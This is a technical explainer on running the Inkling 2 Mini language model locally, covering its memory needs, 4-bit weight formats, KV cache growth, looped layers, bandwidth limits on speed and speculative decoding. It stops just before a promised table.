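# Running Inkling 2 Mini locally on MacBooks and the Nvidia DGX Spark

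## What Inkling 2 Mini is and what it means to run a model locally

Inkling 2 Mini is a language model small enough to run on a laptop. Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, released it on 20 November 2026 with open weights, which means anyone can download the trained numbers that make up the model. It accepts text and images and produces text. Most people use language models through a hosted service, sending prompts to a company's data centre and receiving replies from it. Running a model locally means doing all the computation on your own machine. After the download, this requires no internet connection and has no per-use fee.

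Mira Murati, a former chief technology officer of OpenAI, founded the lab, according to Faisal's *Thinking Machines Ships Inkling 2 Mini* (2026). The lab also operates Tinker, a hosted platform where customers run models and fine-tune them (train them further) on their own data.

The lab's other models are far too large for a laptop. A model's size is usually measured by its number of weights, or parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts and that turn an input into an output. The lab's first open-weights model, presented in Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026), has 975 billion weights, which take up nearly 490 GB at four bits each. Inkling 2 Small, the subject of Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026), has 594 billion. Its official files take about 393 GB, according to *Best home rig for Inkling 2 Small* on RigBase, a site that collects speeds from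 home hardware. That is more than twelve times the memory of a 32 GB MacBook, while the Mini's files take about 20 GB.

The table lists the models in the family. Its fourth column shows the number of active parameters, which are the weights the model uses for any one token. A token is the unit of text a model reads and writes, often a word or part of one.

| Model | Release (2026) | Total parameters | Active parameters | Inputs |
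|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling | 15 July | 975 billion | 41 billion | text, images, audio |
| Inkling-Small | 30 July | 276 billion | 12 billion | text, images, audio |
| Inkling 2 Small | 5 November | 594 billion | 17 billion | text, images |
| Inkling 2 Mini | 20 November | 26.4 billion | 3.4 billion | text, images |

Inkling-Small is easy to confuse with Inkling 2 Small. Inkling-Small, described in Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling-Small* (2026), is a first-generation model with less than half as many parameters as Inkling 2 Small.

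The Mini is licensed under Apache 2.0, which, as Faisal notes, allows commercial use and fine-tuning without a separate agreement. Its weights were public from the first day. The lab had initially offered Inkling 2 Small through Tinker with closed weights and planned to publish them a week later, after outside safety testing.

### One request, from loading to reply

Running the model requires an inference engine, a program that loads the weights and carries out the arithmetic. According to TrustList's software directory entry *Inkling 2 Mini*, the lab names vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp and Ollama among the engines that support the Mini. Ollama needs only one command, which its *inkling-2-mini* page gives as `ollama run inkling-2-mini`. The command downloads the 20 GB file the first time it is run.

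The engine first copies the weights from disk into memory, where they stay for later requests. They have to be in memory because the model uses billions of them for every token, and reading from disk is much slower than reading from memory.

When the user enters a prompt, the engine splits it into tokens, usually somewhat more than one per word for English text. A separate component converts any image into the same internal form as the text. In the compressed copies that the company Unsloth publishes, this component is an extra 639 MB file, according to Unsloth's *Inkling 2 Mini* guide. The engine then runs the whole prompt through the model, a phase called prefill. Because every token of the prompt is available from the start, the graphics processor can work on many of them at once.

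Writing the reply is a separate phase called decode. The model calculates a probability for every token that could come next. The engine picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the model produces a token that marks the end. Each token depends on the ones before it, so in plain decoding the engine has to generate tokens one at a time. The reply also includes the chain of thought, which is reasoning the model writes out before its answer, so a user may wait through thousands of tokens for a short answer.

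In *Getting 101 tok/s from Inkling 2 Mini in vLLM on one GB10*, Anand (2026) measured the Mini's prefill and decode speeds on a desktop machine with Nvidia's GB10 chip, the one in the DGX Spark. With a prompt of about 32,000 tokens, the first token of the reply appeared after 9.7 seconds, so prefill ran at roughly 3,300 tokens per second. Decode ran at 101 tokens per second for a single request. At these speeds, processing a long document takes less time than generating a reply a tenth as long.

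The context is the text that the model can take into account at once. It includes the prompt, attached documents, earlier turns of the conversation and the reply so far. The Mini's context can hold up to one million tokens, which is several long novels. The engine stores intermediate results for every token in the context so that it doesn't have to calculate them again. These stored results, called the KV cache, take up memory on top of the weights. People who run the model at home often set a lower context limit. Anand allowed 131,072 tokens, and the example settings in Unsloth's guide allow about 32,000.

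How much of the model takes part in each step depends on its design. The Mini is a mixture of experts. Most of its weights sit in parallel sub-networks, the experts, and for each token a small router selects 8 experts out of 128. Every token also passes through parts that all tokens share, such as the attention layers, which connect it to earlier text. Altogether 3.4 billion weights are active for a token, as the lab states in Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026). That is about 13 percent of the total. (Ollama and Unsloth list 5.4 billion, a count that includes repeats, because half of the layers run three times per token.)

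This design reduces arithmetic but not memory use, because the next token may need a different set of experts and the engine has to keep all 128 available. Pruning did reduce the memory needed. Constantin reports in *Inkling 2 Mini runs on a laptop and built a flight sim* (2026) that the lab cut two-thirds of the model's experts during training, then retrained the rest on a trillion tokens from a larger internal Inkling model. If the remaining third is 128 experts, the model started with 384.

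### Unified memory and the two machines

In an ordinary desktop PC, the main processor and the graphics processor each have their own memory. The graphics processor does most of the arithmetic for a language model, and it can read at full speed only from the video memory on its own card, which is often small. Among the graphics cards in RigBase's *Can my rig run Inkling 2 Mini?* (2026), the RX 9070 XT has 16 GB, which is too little for the official weights. The RTX 4090 has 24 GB, enough to hold the weights with about 4 GB left for the context and everything else. The same PC may have 64 GB of main memory, but the graphics processor reaches it over a much slower link. Engines such as llama.cpp can split a model between the two memories, but the model then runs more slowly.

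Unified memory is a single pool shared by the CPU and the graphics processor. A laptop with 32 GB can give most of it to the graphics processor, so it can hold a model that doesn't fit on a 16 GB graphics card, even if the card has a faster processor. The advantage is capacity, but how quickly the processor can read from the pool varies a great deal between machines.

Apple has built Macs this way since 2020, when it began replacing Intel's processors with its own chips, called Apple silicon. MacBooks come with different amounts of memory, and the owner cannot add more later.

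The DGX Spark is Nvidia's small desktop computer for AI work. *First look at the DGX Spark*, a hands-on account of a unit that Nvidia supplied, compares its size to that of a Mac mini. Its GB10 chip combines a main processor and a graphics processor, which share 128 GB of unified memory. This is several times what Inkling 2 Mini needs, and owners use these machines for much larger models. In *Inkling on Two DGX Sparks*, Suiche describes a setup in which two machines together hold Inkling-Small's 170.7 GB of weights.

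Thinking Machines Lab sets out the hardware requirement in the Mini's model card, the document that accompanies the weights. As TrustList reports it, the lab lists two kinds of machine as enough for inference, which means running the model as opposed to training it:

- one Nvidia DGX Spark, or
- an Apple silicon machine with 32 GB of memory or more.

The lab recommends 32 GB of video memory for other graphics processors. RigBase reads the model card slightly differently and treats 32 GB as a recommendation for Macs too. It isn't a hard limit in either account. RigBase itself says about 24 GB of video memory is enough, and Unsloth offers compressed copies for machines with 16 GB. According to TrustList, the lab's requirement covers only memory, with no particular generation of Apple chip specified and no speed promised, so an old MacBook with 32 GB meets it.

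### What "runs on a laptop" can mean

The lab introduced the Mini as "small enough to run on your laptop", and most coverage has repeated some version of the phrase. It can mean that the model fits in the laptop's memory, runs fast enough to use, or does useful work, and the evidence for each claim is different.

The model fits if the machine has enough memory for the weights, the KV cache and the other programs running at the same time. The official requirement covers only whether the model fits.

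Whether the model is fast enough depends on the task. RigBase lists a user's measurement of 29.95 tokens per second, with a short prompt, on a Mac mini with an M5 Pro chip and 64 GB of memory. Few people read that fast, so the speed is ample for conversation, but long tasks such as programming can be slow. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* (2026) reports that the model wrote about 152,000 tokens per task on average in the independent tester's Intelligence Index, a collection of demanding tests. Writing that many tokens would take around 85 minutes at the Mac mini's speed, or 25 minutes at the 101 tokens per second that Anand reached. Both estimates are probably too low, since decoding slows as the context fills. Artificial Analysis itself recorded 9.0 minutes per task.

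The Mini scored 20 on the Intelligence Index, level with Qwen3.8 27B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba that uses about five times as many parameters per token. Inkling 2 Small scored 31. GPT-6 Luna, a hosted model from OpenAI, scored 28 at a cost of $0.15 per task, while the Mini cost $0.59 per task at the lab's own hosted prices. A user with a good connection can therefore get better results for less money from a hosted model, so the reasons to choose the Mini have to be benefits of running a model locally other than price. The Mini is stronger in programming. It resolved 48.2 percent of the tasks in DeepSWE v1.1, which tests a model's ability to work through software tasks as an agent. The lab gives this as the best result of any open-weights model with fewer than 100 billion parameters. Inkling 2 Small resolved 72.1 percent.

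These scores are for the official weights, and a laptop that runs the same files runs the same model. In practice, the scores carry over only if the laptop also has enough memory for the context that a long task builds up, and if its owner is willing to wait. A compressed copy that fits on a smaller machine is a slightly different model and may score lower. The lab's best-known demonstration, a flight simulator that the Mini wrote offline during a flight, is evidence that the model fitted, ran fast enough and did something useful on one laptop, a MacBook Pro with 48 GB of memory. That is 50% more memory than the lab's stated minimum.

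## Why 20 GB of weights needs a 32 GB machine

Besides the 20 GB of weights, a machine running Inkling 2 Mini needs memory for the KV cache, the engine's workspace, the operating system and any other open programs. If the total exceeds the machine's memory, the engine may stop with an error, or the operating system may start moving data between memory and disk, which makes the model very slow.

The two figures in the title use different units. File sizes usually count a gigabyte as one billion bytes, while memory makers count it as 2^30 bytes, or about 1.074 billion, which engineers write as GiB. RigBase lists the size of Inkling 2 Small both ways, as 393 GB and 366 GiB. A 32 GB Mac has 32 GiB of memory, or 34.4 billion bytes. The extra 2.4 GB matters for a model that nearly fills the machine. Below, a GB is one billion bytes, except in the name of a machine.

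### How the weights shrink from 53 GB to 15 GB

Quantisation means storing each weight with fewer bits. BF16, a common format for language models, uses 16 bits, or two bytes, per weight, so the Mini's 26.4 billion weights would take 52.8 GB, slightly more than the memory of a 48 GB MacBook Pro.

Fewer bits allow fewer distinct values, so numbers often have to be rounded when they are stored. Thinking Machines Lab's *End‑to‑End 4‑Bit Training* gives the example of storing 3.2 in a format whose nearest values are 3 and 4. Rounding to 3 introduces a quantisation error of −0.2. One error of this size hardly matters on its own, but rounding occurs billions of times in a model.

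Most of the Mini's weights are in NVFP4, Nvidia's 4-bit format. One bit holds the sign, and the other three select a magnitude from 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. Most of the model's weights are much smaller than the nonzero magnitudes, and their typical size varies across the model. NVFP4 therefore divides the weights into blocks of 16, and the weights in each block share an 8-bit scale. To recover a weight, the engine multiplies its 4-bit value by its block's scale.

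Suppose the scale of a block is 1/64 and one of its weights should be 0.05. Dividing 0.05 by the scale gives 3.2, which rounds to 3. The file stores the pattern for 3, and the engine reads it back as 3/64, or about 0.047. A block of larger weights would have a larger scale and larger rounding errors. Small blocks help because an unusually large weight reduces the precision of only the 15 other weights in its block.

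The scales take up space too. A block of 16 weights needs 16 × 4 = 64 bits for the values and 8 for the scale, for a total of 72 bits, or 4.5 bits per weight. MXFP8 works the same way with 8-bit values and blocks of 32, so it needs 8.25 bits per weight.

| Format | Bits per weight | 26.4 billion weights would take |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 16 | 52.8 GB |
| MXFP8 | (32 × 8 + 8) ÷ 32 = 8.25 | 27.2 GB |
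| NVFP4 | (16 × 4 + 8) ÷ 16 = 4.5 | 14.9 GB |

The Mini also has a scale for each expert, which Unsloth says an engine must support to run it. These scales are so few that they add almost nothing to the model's size.

### Where the other 5 GB comes from

The official files take about 20 GB, not 14.9 GB, because Thinking Machines Lab did not use NVFP4 throughout. It stored the last four of the model's 24 layers in MXFP8. The low-bit formats also cover only part of each layer. Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling 2 Mini, Cutting-edge Performance for your Local Setup* (2026) describes the expert weights as NVFP4 and MXFP8. Unsloth's closest copy of the model stores the weights outside the experts in BF16.

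The published parameter counts are enough for an estimate of how much each part contributes. A token uses 8 of the 128 experts in a layer, or one sixteenth of the expert weights, plus everything that all tokens share. If E is the number of expert weights in billions and S is the number of shared ones, then:

- E + S = 26.4 (all weights)
- E/16 + S = 3.4 (active weights)

Subtracting the lower line from the upper one gives 15/16 × E = 23.0, so E is about 24.5 and S is about 1.9. The table assumes that the experts are spread evenly over the 24 layers and that everything else is in BF16.

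| Part (estimated) | Weights | Format | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts in the first 20 layers | 20.4 billion | NVFP4 | 11.5 GB |
| Experts in the last 4 layers | 4.1 billion | MXFP8 | 4.2 GB |
| Everything else | 1.9 billion | BF16 | 3.7 GB |
| Total | 26.4 billion | | 19.4 GB |

The result is close to the official figure, and the average is about six bits per weight. The shared parts are 7 percent of the weights but take up nearly a fifth of the space. Shrinking them would save only a little over 2 GB, and an error in them affects every token because all tokens pass through them.

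Unsloth's largest file roughly matches this arithmetic. It holds the same values but uses 16 bits for the weights that were in MXFP8, so it should take 23.4 GB, and Unsloth lists it at 24 GB. RigBase's *Best home rig for Inkling 2 Mini* lists an exact copy, with both expert formats intact and the rest in BF16, at 22.9 GB, which is 3.5 GB more than the estimate. Either that copy also uses more bits for some expert weights, or the official files use fewer than 16 bits for some of the shared weights. The division in the table is therefore approximate, though the total of about 20 GB is firm.

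The main model comes with two smaller components, an image encoder and a draft model that proposes tokens for the main model to check. Unsloth's separate copy of the encoder is 639 MB in a 16-bit format, so it has roughly 320 million weights. Users who only want text can leave it out. *Hill-climbing Inkling 2 Mini inference on one RTX PRO 6000* (Rogge, 2026) reports that the official files include the draft model, and Hugging Face says it needs little memory. The 20 GB probably already includes it.

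### What training in NVFP4 changes

Many 4-bit models start as 16-bit ones. Their makers round the weights after training, which introduces errors that the model wasn't trained to compensate for. To reduce the effect of these errors, they often calibrate the conversion by running sample text through the model and choosing scales that keep its outputs close to the original's, though some loss usually remains.

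Thinking Machines Lab did the rounding during training. It describes the method for Inkling 2 Small, but says it trained most of the Mini's weights in NVFP4 too. Training a language model alternates between a forward pass, which makes predictions, and a backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the weights to improve those predictions. In Inkling 2 Small, the forward pass used NVFP4 for the expert layers from the start of pretraining to the end of reinforcement learning. Every prediction the model learned from already included the effects of rounding, so training could find weights that work well despite the rounding errors, and the lab needed no calibration at the end.

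The backward pass used MXFP8 because errors affect it differently. Random errors largely cancel out, since each adjustment averages over many tokens, but errors in a consistent direction add up over thousands of steps. To counter this, the lab used stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random, with the odds set to preserve the average. For example, 3.2 becomes 3 four times out of five and 4 the rest of the time, which still averages 3.2. Low precision also made the lab's largest jobs 8 percent faster in pretraining and 20 percent faster in reinforcement learning than using MXFP8 for everything.

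The 20 GB version of the Mini is the original, which is why Ollama advertises its copy as having no quantisation loss. Laptop owners aren't missing a better 53 GB version, as they would be if the lab had shrunk the model after training. But the lab says that NVFP4 greatly increases quantisation error compared with the other two formats, so a Mini trained entirely in BF16 might have been somewhat better. The lab used MXFP8 for the last four layers, which suggests that it found rounding more harmful there. Files smaller than 20 GB are rounded further after training.

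NVFP4 saves memory even on chips that can't calculate in it. The lab trains on Nvidia's GB300, which has special circuits for the format. A processor without such circuits can expand each block's values to 16 bits just before using them, so only the compact form stays in memory. Ollama offers a 20 GB NVFP4 build for MLX, Apple's machine learning software for its own chips.

### Removing two-thirds of the experts

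Quantisation reduces the bits per weight in a model that already has fewer weights because of pruning. The Mini probably started with 384 experts per layer, as many as Inkling 2 Small has, and kept 128.

With 384 experts per layer at the same precision, the files would have been roughly 51 GB by the estimate above, too large for a Mac with 48 GB of memory. Pruning reduces the arithmetic much less than it reduces the file size, because each token uses only a few experts.

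A network that loses most of its experts performs worse at first, because its router was trained to send some tokens to experts that no longer exist, and the remaining experts have to process those tokens instead. Thinking Machines Lab repaired the Mini by retraining it on a trillion tokens generated by a larger, more capable Inkling model, a process the lab calls "healing". Such training can restore skills, but the network still has fewer weights in which to store facts. According to the lab, a model's knowledge depends mostly on its total number of parameters, and the Mini's score on a test of factual accuracy is in line with other models of its size.

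### How the KV cache grows

The weights take the same amount of memory for a one-line question as for a whole book, but the KV cache grows with the length of the text. It stores keys and values, two lists of numbers that each attention layer computes for every token. When the model processes a later token, it compares that token with the stored keys to pick out the relevant earlier tokens, then combines their values. Each layer does this in several parallel units called heads.

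The blogger sankalp, explaining the code of a small language model called nanochat, gives the dimensions of its cache. Multiplying them together, and then by the bytes per number, gives the size for one request:

> cache size = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × tokens × bytes per number

The factor of 2 accounts for the cache holding both keys and values. An engine that handles several requests at once needs a separate cache for each request.

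The Mini is a looped transformer with 24 stored layers. The middle 12 run three times, so each token passes through 12 + 3 × 12 = 48 layers. Looping saves a lot of memory for weights, since 48 separate layers would nearly double the size of the files, but it doesn't ordinarily save any for the cache. In *Looped Latent Attention*, O'Neill and Reid (2026) note that looped transformers store separate keys and values for every pass. A layer's weights stay the same, but its input comes from the previous pass, so its keys and values differ each time. O'Neill and Reid found regular patterns across the passes and propose a way to compress the keys and values. Without such a method, the number of layers in the formula is 48 for the Mini.

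For the remaining terms, this estimate assumes eight key-value heads with 128 numbers each, at two bytes per number, which would be ordinary for a model of this size. Each pass would then add 2 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 4,096 bytes per token, and 48 passes would add nearly 200,000 bytes. A context of 32,768 tokens would need 6.4 GB, and a million tokens would need 197 GB, more memory than a DGX Spark has.

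The real figure is probably much lower, because not every layer has to store keys and values for the whole context. Rajput, Sheng and colleagues (2024) describe a design that includes sliding-window (local) attention, in which a layer keeps keys and values only for a small number of recent tokens, so its part of the cache soon stops growing. The first Inkling model uses this method in 55 of its 66 layers, according to the machine-learning writer Raschka. The other 11 use global attention, which covers the whole context. Inkling 2 Small also mixes local and global attention.

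Constantin describes the Mini's 24 layers as four blocks of six, the same length as that pattern. If each block has one global layer, the two outer blocks make one global pass each and the two looped blocks make three each, for a total of eight. Only the cache for those eight passes grows with the context, by about 33,000 bytes per token in total. The 40 local passes add a fixed amount, about 0.17 GB if the window is 1,024 tokens. On these assumptions, the whole cache takes about 1.2 GB at 32,768 tokens, 4.5 GB at 131,072 and 33 GB at one million.

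A home setup supports the smaller estimate. RigBase lists a machine from the user Tech2wild that runs the Mini with up to 458,752 tokens of context on two RTX 3090 cards, with 48 GB of memory in total. The 4-bit weights take at least 13 GB. If all 48 passes were global, a context of that length would need 90 GB of cache, or 45 GB with one byte per number, and neither would fit beside the weights. With eight global passes, it needs 15 GB. The Mini could instead have fewer or smaller heads than assumed here, but either way its cache must be well below the 200,000 bytes per token of the all-global case.

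### What is left for context on a Mac

macOS limits how much of the unified memory the graphics processor can use, so that the rest of the system keeps working. The default share depends on the machine and the version of macOS, and is usually between two-thirds and three-quarters. llama.cpp prints the limit when it starts on a Mac. An administrator can raise it, at the risk of leaving too little for macOS and other programs.

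A 24 GB Mac is too small because three-quarters of its memory is 19.3 GB, which is less than the weights alone. The next common size is 32 GB. Unsloth's largest file is itself 24 GB, and loading it on a 24 GB Mac would leave less than 2 GB for macOS, the cache and everything else. Unsloth says this file runs in 24 GB, which is more realistic for a PC, where the figure can refer to the main memory and the graphics card's memory combined. A 24 GB graphics card also suits the model better than a 24 GB Mac, because the operating system and most programs use the PC's other memory. RigBase lists an RTX 4090 that runs the 22.9 GB copy with a prompt of about 8,000 tokens.

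The next table estimates the longest context for Macs with two different memory sizes. The estimates allow 20 GB for the weights and 1 GB for the engine's workspace, and assume two bytes per number in the cache. The workspace needn't grow with the prompt, because an engine can process a long prompt in pieces. Anand used pieces of 4,096 tokens.

| Mac and share for graphics | Graphics limit | Room for the cache | Context with 8 global passes | Context with 48 global passes |
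|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 GB, two-thirds | 22.9 GB | 1.9 GB | about 50,000 tokens | about 10,000 tokens |
| 32 GB, three-quarters | 25.8 GB | 4.8 GB | about 140,000 tokens | about 24,000 tokens |
| 48 GB, two-thirds | 34.4 GB | 13.4 GB | about 400,000 tokens | about 68,000 tokens |
| 48 GB, three-quarters | 38.7 GB | 17.7 GB | about 530,000 tokens | about 90,000 tokens |

The column for eight global passes is more likely, but all the context lengths are estimates, and the number of heads alone could change them by a factor of two or more. The room for the cache is more certain. On a 32 GB Mac, the weights take up so much of the graphics limit that a small increase in the limit more than doubles the room left. For the same reason, a 48 GB Mac has 50% more memory but at least 3.7 times as much room for context.

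Even the lowest estimate, 10,000 tokens, is enough for a short conversation. Programming needs more, because the files the model opens, the output of its tools and its chain of thought all accumulate in the context. With 50,000 tokens, a 32 GB Mac can handle a modest project, but the engine or the user will sometimes have to drop or summarise earlier material.

Some engines can store the cache with one byte per number, which halves its size and so roughly doubles the context that fits, though it may reduce accuracy. A 32 GB Mac still couldn't hold the advertised million tokens. Assuming eight global passes, the cache would take 16 GB, which together with the weights exceeds the machine's entire memory. A 48 GB Mac might just fit both with the limit at three-quarters of its memory. The DGX Spark has more than enough memory, and RigBase lists a run on one with an 8-bit cache and a prompt of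 949,953 tokens.

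## What limits the speed: memory bandwidth, looped layers and draft models

Once the weights are in memory, the speed of Inkling 2 Mini's replies depends mostly on memory bandwidth, the amount of data the processor can read from memory per second. *NVIDIA DGX Spark vs Apple Silicon* (Aleinikov, 2026) gives 273 GB/s for the DGX Spark and 614 GB/s for Apple's M5 Max chip with 40 graphics cores. The DGX Spark's memory connection has 256 data lines, each carrying 8.533 gigabits per second, which add up to 273 GB/s.

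### Why replies to one user depend on bandwidth

In plain decoding, the processor has to read all the weights that a token uses. It can't keep them for the next token, because a chip's own fast memory typically holds tens of megabytes, while the weights for one token of the Mini take up several gigabytes.

The processor performs only two operations with each weight: it multiplies the weight by a number and adds the result to a running total. At 4.5 bits per weight, the DGX Spark can read about 485 billion weights per second, so decoding for one user requires about one trillion operations per second. Nvidia rates the chip at 1,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, a figure that assumes the chip can skip many zeros. Even at half that rate, the processor would spend more than 99 percent of its time waiting for weights. Doubling the memory bandwidth could therefore nearly double the decoding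 speed for one user, while doubling the computing power would not increase it.

Dividing the bandwidth by the data needed for each token gives an upper limit on decode speed:

> tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

Real engines stay below this ceiling. They lose time starting each operation and choosing the next token, and they rarely use the full bandwidth.

The ceiling applies to a single request. An engine that serves several requests together can read a weight once and use it for all of them. In Anand's tests on a GB10 machine, four simultaneous requests produced a combined 195.7 tokens per second, almost twice the speed of one request. A person chatting with the model at home usually sends one request at a time, so they don't benefit.

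### Why prefill depends on computing power

During prefill, the engine can read a weight once and apply it to many tokens of the prompt. Each token uses 8 of the 128 experts, so each expert receives an average of 256 tokens from one of Anand's 4,096-token pieces. The processor therefore does 256 times as much arithmetic with each expert weight it reads as in decode, and 4,096 times as much with each weight that all tokens share.

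The engine processed Anand's 32,000-token prompt in eight pieces. Reading the necessary weights for all eight would take about one second at the DGX Spark's full bandwidth, but Anand measured 9.7 seconds, so arithmetic and other processing must account for most of the wait.

A comparison with a Mac supports this. RigBase quotes a claim by EXO Labs, which develops software for local models, that a MacBook Pro with an M5 Max processes 1,750 prompt tokens per second. That is about half of Anand's prefill speed, even though the M5 Max has more than twice the bandwidth. The two setups differ in software and perhaps in prompt length, but if bandwidth alone determined prefill speed, the Mac would have been well ahead.

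### The loop

The Mini's loop covers the middle two of its four six-layer blocks, as Constantin reports. If the layers are numbered from 0 to 23, the looped ones are layers 6 to 17, according to Aleinikov (2026), in *Inkling 2 Mini & Looped Transformers*. A token therefore takes this path:

| Layers | Passes | Layer applications |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 1 | 6 |
| 6 to 17 | 3 | 36 |
| 18 to 23 | 1 | 6 |
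| Total | | 48 |

The output of layer 17 goes back into layer 6 twice before it moves on to layer 18. This gives the model more steps to process each token before it predicts the next one.

### Three parameter counts

Three different parameter counts appear in descriptions of the Mini, and they answer different questions.

| Count | What it includes | What it determines |
|---|---|---|
| 26.4 billion | every weight in the model | how much memory the weights need |
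| 3.4 billion | the distinct weights used for one token | how sparse the model is |
| 5.4 billion | the weights used for one token, with repeats | how much arithmetic and reading a token needs |

According to TrustList, each extra pass through the loop adds about one billion to the weight count, so two extra passes raise it from 3.4 to 5.4 billion.

Each repeat slows the model because the processor has to read the looped weights from memory again. The weights that a token uses in the 12 looped layers take up more than half a gigabyte even at four bits per weight, so by the time the token returns to layer 6, the processor has replaced that layer's weights in its cache with those of later layers. The router may also choose different experts on the second pass because its input has changed.

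Artificial Analysis gives a fourth figure, 3.1 billion distinct weights per text token. This is probably lower than the lab's 3.4 billion because it excludes the image encoder, which text doesn't need and which is about the size of the difference.

Comparing the Mini with other small models by active parameters therefore overestimates its speed. If decode speed depended on 3.4 billion weights in a single format, its ceiling would be 59 percent higher. According to RigBase, looping is the main reason the Mini is slower than typical mixture-of-experts models with a similar active parameter count.

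### What the loop saves

According to Constantin, Thinking Machines Lab justifies the extra work by comparing the model with a version without loops. That version cost 7.5 percent less to train but needed 2.4 times as much compute at run time to perform equally well.

The model without loops uses more compute in total, even though it does less work per token, because it has to write more tokens. If it used 3.4 billion weights per token, it would have to write about 3.8 times as many tokens as the looped model to use 2.4 times as much compute. In a related result, the lab found that a research model with an adjustable number of loops wrote shorter chains of thought as the number of loops increased. On a laptop, where every token takes noticeable time, a model that is slower per token can still finish sooner if it writes fewer tokens.

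The lab may have added the loops for only part of the training, which could explain why removing them saves only 7.5 percent of the training cost. If the loops had run throughout, removing them should have saved far more, since the model would have used 37 percent fewer weights per token.

The comparison comes from the lab's own tests, and the benefit depends on the task. In the research model, extra passes improved results on tests that require finding and combining information in long texts, but not on factual tests such as SimpleQA Verified. For someone who mainly asks the Mini for facts, the loop slows responses and provides little benefit.

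The time a task takes depends on both the speed per token and the number of tokens. Qwen3.8 27B, which has the same Intelligence Index score as the Mini, is a dense model, so it uses all of its weights for every token. In a 16-bit format, it would read 54 GB per token, five times as much as the Mini. Artificial Analysis found that the Mini wrote 38 percent more tokens per task, which reduces its expected speed advantage per task to about 3.6 times. In the measurements, Qwen took 38.2 minutes per task, 4.2 times as long as the Mini.

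Researchers are also trying to make loops faster. *Mixture-of-Loops Transformer* (Bai, 2026) proposes a design in which each pass starts again from the original input token and reads the keys and values that the previous pass stored for earlier tokens. Because a pass doesn't depend on the previous pass over the same token, the model can generate each token with a single trip through its layers. In a speed test, a version with about 113 million parameters took 996.6 milliseconds, against 1,000.6 for a comparable model without loops. Mini owners can't turn this on as a setting, because the model has to be trained for it. Bai adapted an existing model with 0.8 billion parameters using 100 billion tokens of further training.

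### Working out the ceiling

The lab's announcement charts models' coding scores against their theoretical decode speeds. The lab calculated these speeds for a single request with 16-bit weights and a bandwidth of 614 GB/s, counting the looped layers' weights each time they are read. The Mini needs 5.4 billion weight reads per token. At two bytes each, that is 10.8 GB, so the theoretical limit is 614 ÷ 10.8, or about 57 tokens per second.

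This is useful for comparing models on equal terms, but the Mini's official files use far fewer than 16 bits per weight. If all the weights were in NVFP4, at 4.5 bits each, generating each token would mean reading about 3.0 GB from memory. The ceiling would rise to about 202 tokens per second at 614 GB/s and 90 on the DGX Spark.

The real files mix three formats, which lowers these figures. The estimate below divides the weights as in the previous section, with everything outside the experts in BF16. None of the four MXFP8 layers is looped.

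| Weights used for one token | Number, with repeats | Data read |
|---|---|---|
| NVFP4 experts (44 layer applications) | 2.8 billion | 1.6 GB |
| MXFP8 experts (4 layer applications) | 0.3 billion | 0.3 GB |
| Everything else | 2.3 billion | 4.7 GB |
| Total | 5.4 billion | 6.5 GB |

The parts outside the experts make up only 7 percent of the stored weights but about 70 percent of the data read for each token. This is because every token uses all of them but only one sixteenth of the experts, and each of their weights takes up more than three times as much space as an expert weight in NVFP4. Compressing them could therefore make decode much faster, at some risk to accuracy.

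The engine also has to read the KV cache for each new token. The cache is about 1.2 GB for a context of 32,768 tokens, using the previous section's lower estimate. It grows as a conversation gets longer, which slows decoding.

| What the engine reads | Data per token | Ceiling at 614 GB/s (M5 Max) | Ceiling at 273 GB/s (DGX Spark) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights in BF16 | 10.8 GB | 57 tokens/s | 25 tokens/s |
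| All weights in NVFP4 | 3.0 GB | 202 tokens/s | 90 tokens/s |
| Official mix (estimate) | 6.5 GB | 94 tokens/s | 42 tokens/s |
| Official mix with 32,768 tokens of context (estimate) | 7.7 GB | 80 tokens/s | 35 tokens/s |

The estimates for the official mix are probably slightly low because they count the image encoder, which text doesn't use. Leaving it out would reduce the data to about 5.9 GB per token and raise the ceilings to 104 and 46. The estimates would also be too low if the lab stored some of the shared weights in fewer than 16 bits.

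The loop's two extra passes account for about 1.8 GB of the 6.5 GB, which lowers the speed ceiling by 28 percent. If all weights had the same format, the passes would lower it by 37 percent. The reduction is smaller in this mix because most of the weights they add are 4-bit expert weights.

Anand's 101 tokens per second on a GB10 machine is higher than every DGX Spark ceiling in the table, including the one for weights entirely in NVFP4. This is possible because the formula assumes the engine produces one token each time it reads the weights, and Anand's setup produces several.

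### Speculative decoding

Plain decoding needs four passes through the model to write four tokens, as vLLM (2026) illustrates in *Exploring Speculative Decoding in vLLM on AMD GPUs*. Speculative decoding can produce several tokens in one pass by guessing them in advance. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DSpark*, trace the method to papers from 2022 and 2023. It uses a small draft model alongside the main one, and each step has four parts:

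1. The draft model proposes the next few tokens. In Anand's setup for the Mini, it proposes seven.
2. The main model processes the proposed tokens together, in a single pass. It calculates its own probabilities for each position, and for the position after the last proposal.
3. The engine goes through the proposals from left to right and accepts them until it reaches one that fails the check. It discards that token and everything after it.
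4. The engine adds one token chosen by the main model, either to replace the rejected proposal or, if all were accepted, to continue the text.

With seven proposals, a step adds one to eight tokens to the reply. The main model can check the proposals together because it already has all the tokens, which is also why it can process a prompt quickly.

The check compares the two models' probabilities for a proposed token. If the main model's probability is at least as high as the draft model's, the engine accepts the token. Otherwise, it accepts the token with a probability equal to the main model's probability divided by the draft model's. For example, if the draft model gives the word "river" a probability of 0.5 and the main model gives it 0.4, the engine accepts it 80 percent of the time. After a rejection, the engine draws a replacement from the tokens to which the draft model gave a lower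 probability than the main model did. These rules reproduce the main model's probabilities exactly, so a poor draft model makes the system slower but doesn't make the answers worse.

The gain depends on how often the main model accepts the proposals. Suppose that it accepts each one with probability a, independently of the others, as long as all the earlier ones have passed. The first of k proposals then survives with probability a, the second with probability a², and so on. The main model's own token always counts, so the expected number of tokens per step is:

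> 1 + a + a² + … + a^k = (1 − a^(k+1)) ÷ (1 − a)

For k = 7 and a = 0.8, this is (1 − 0.168) ÷ 0.2, or about 4.2 tokens per step. The next table gives the result for other values.

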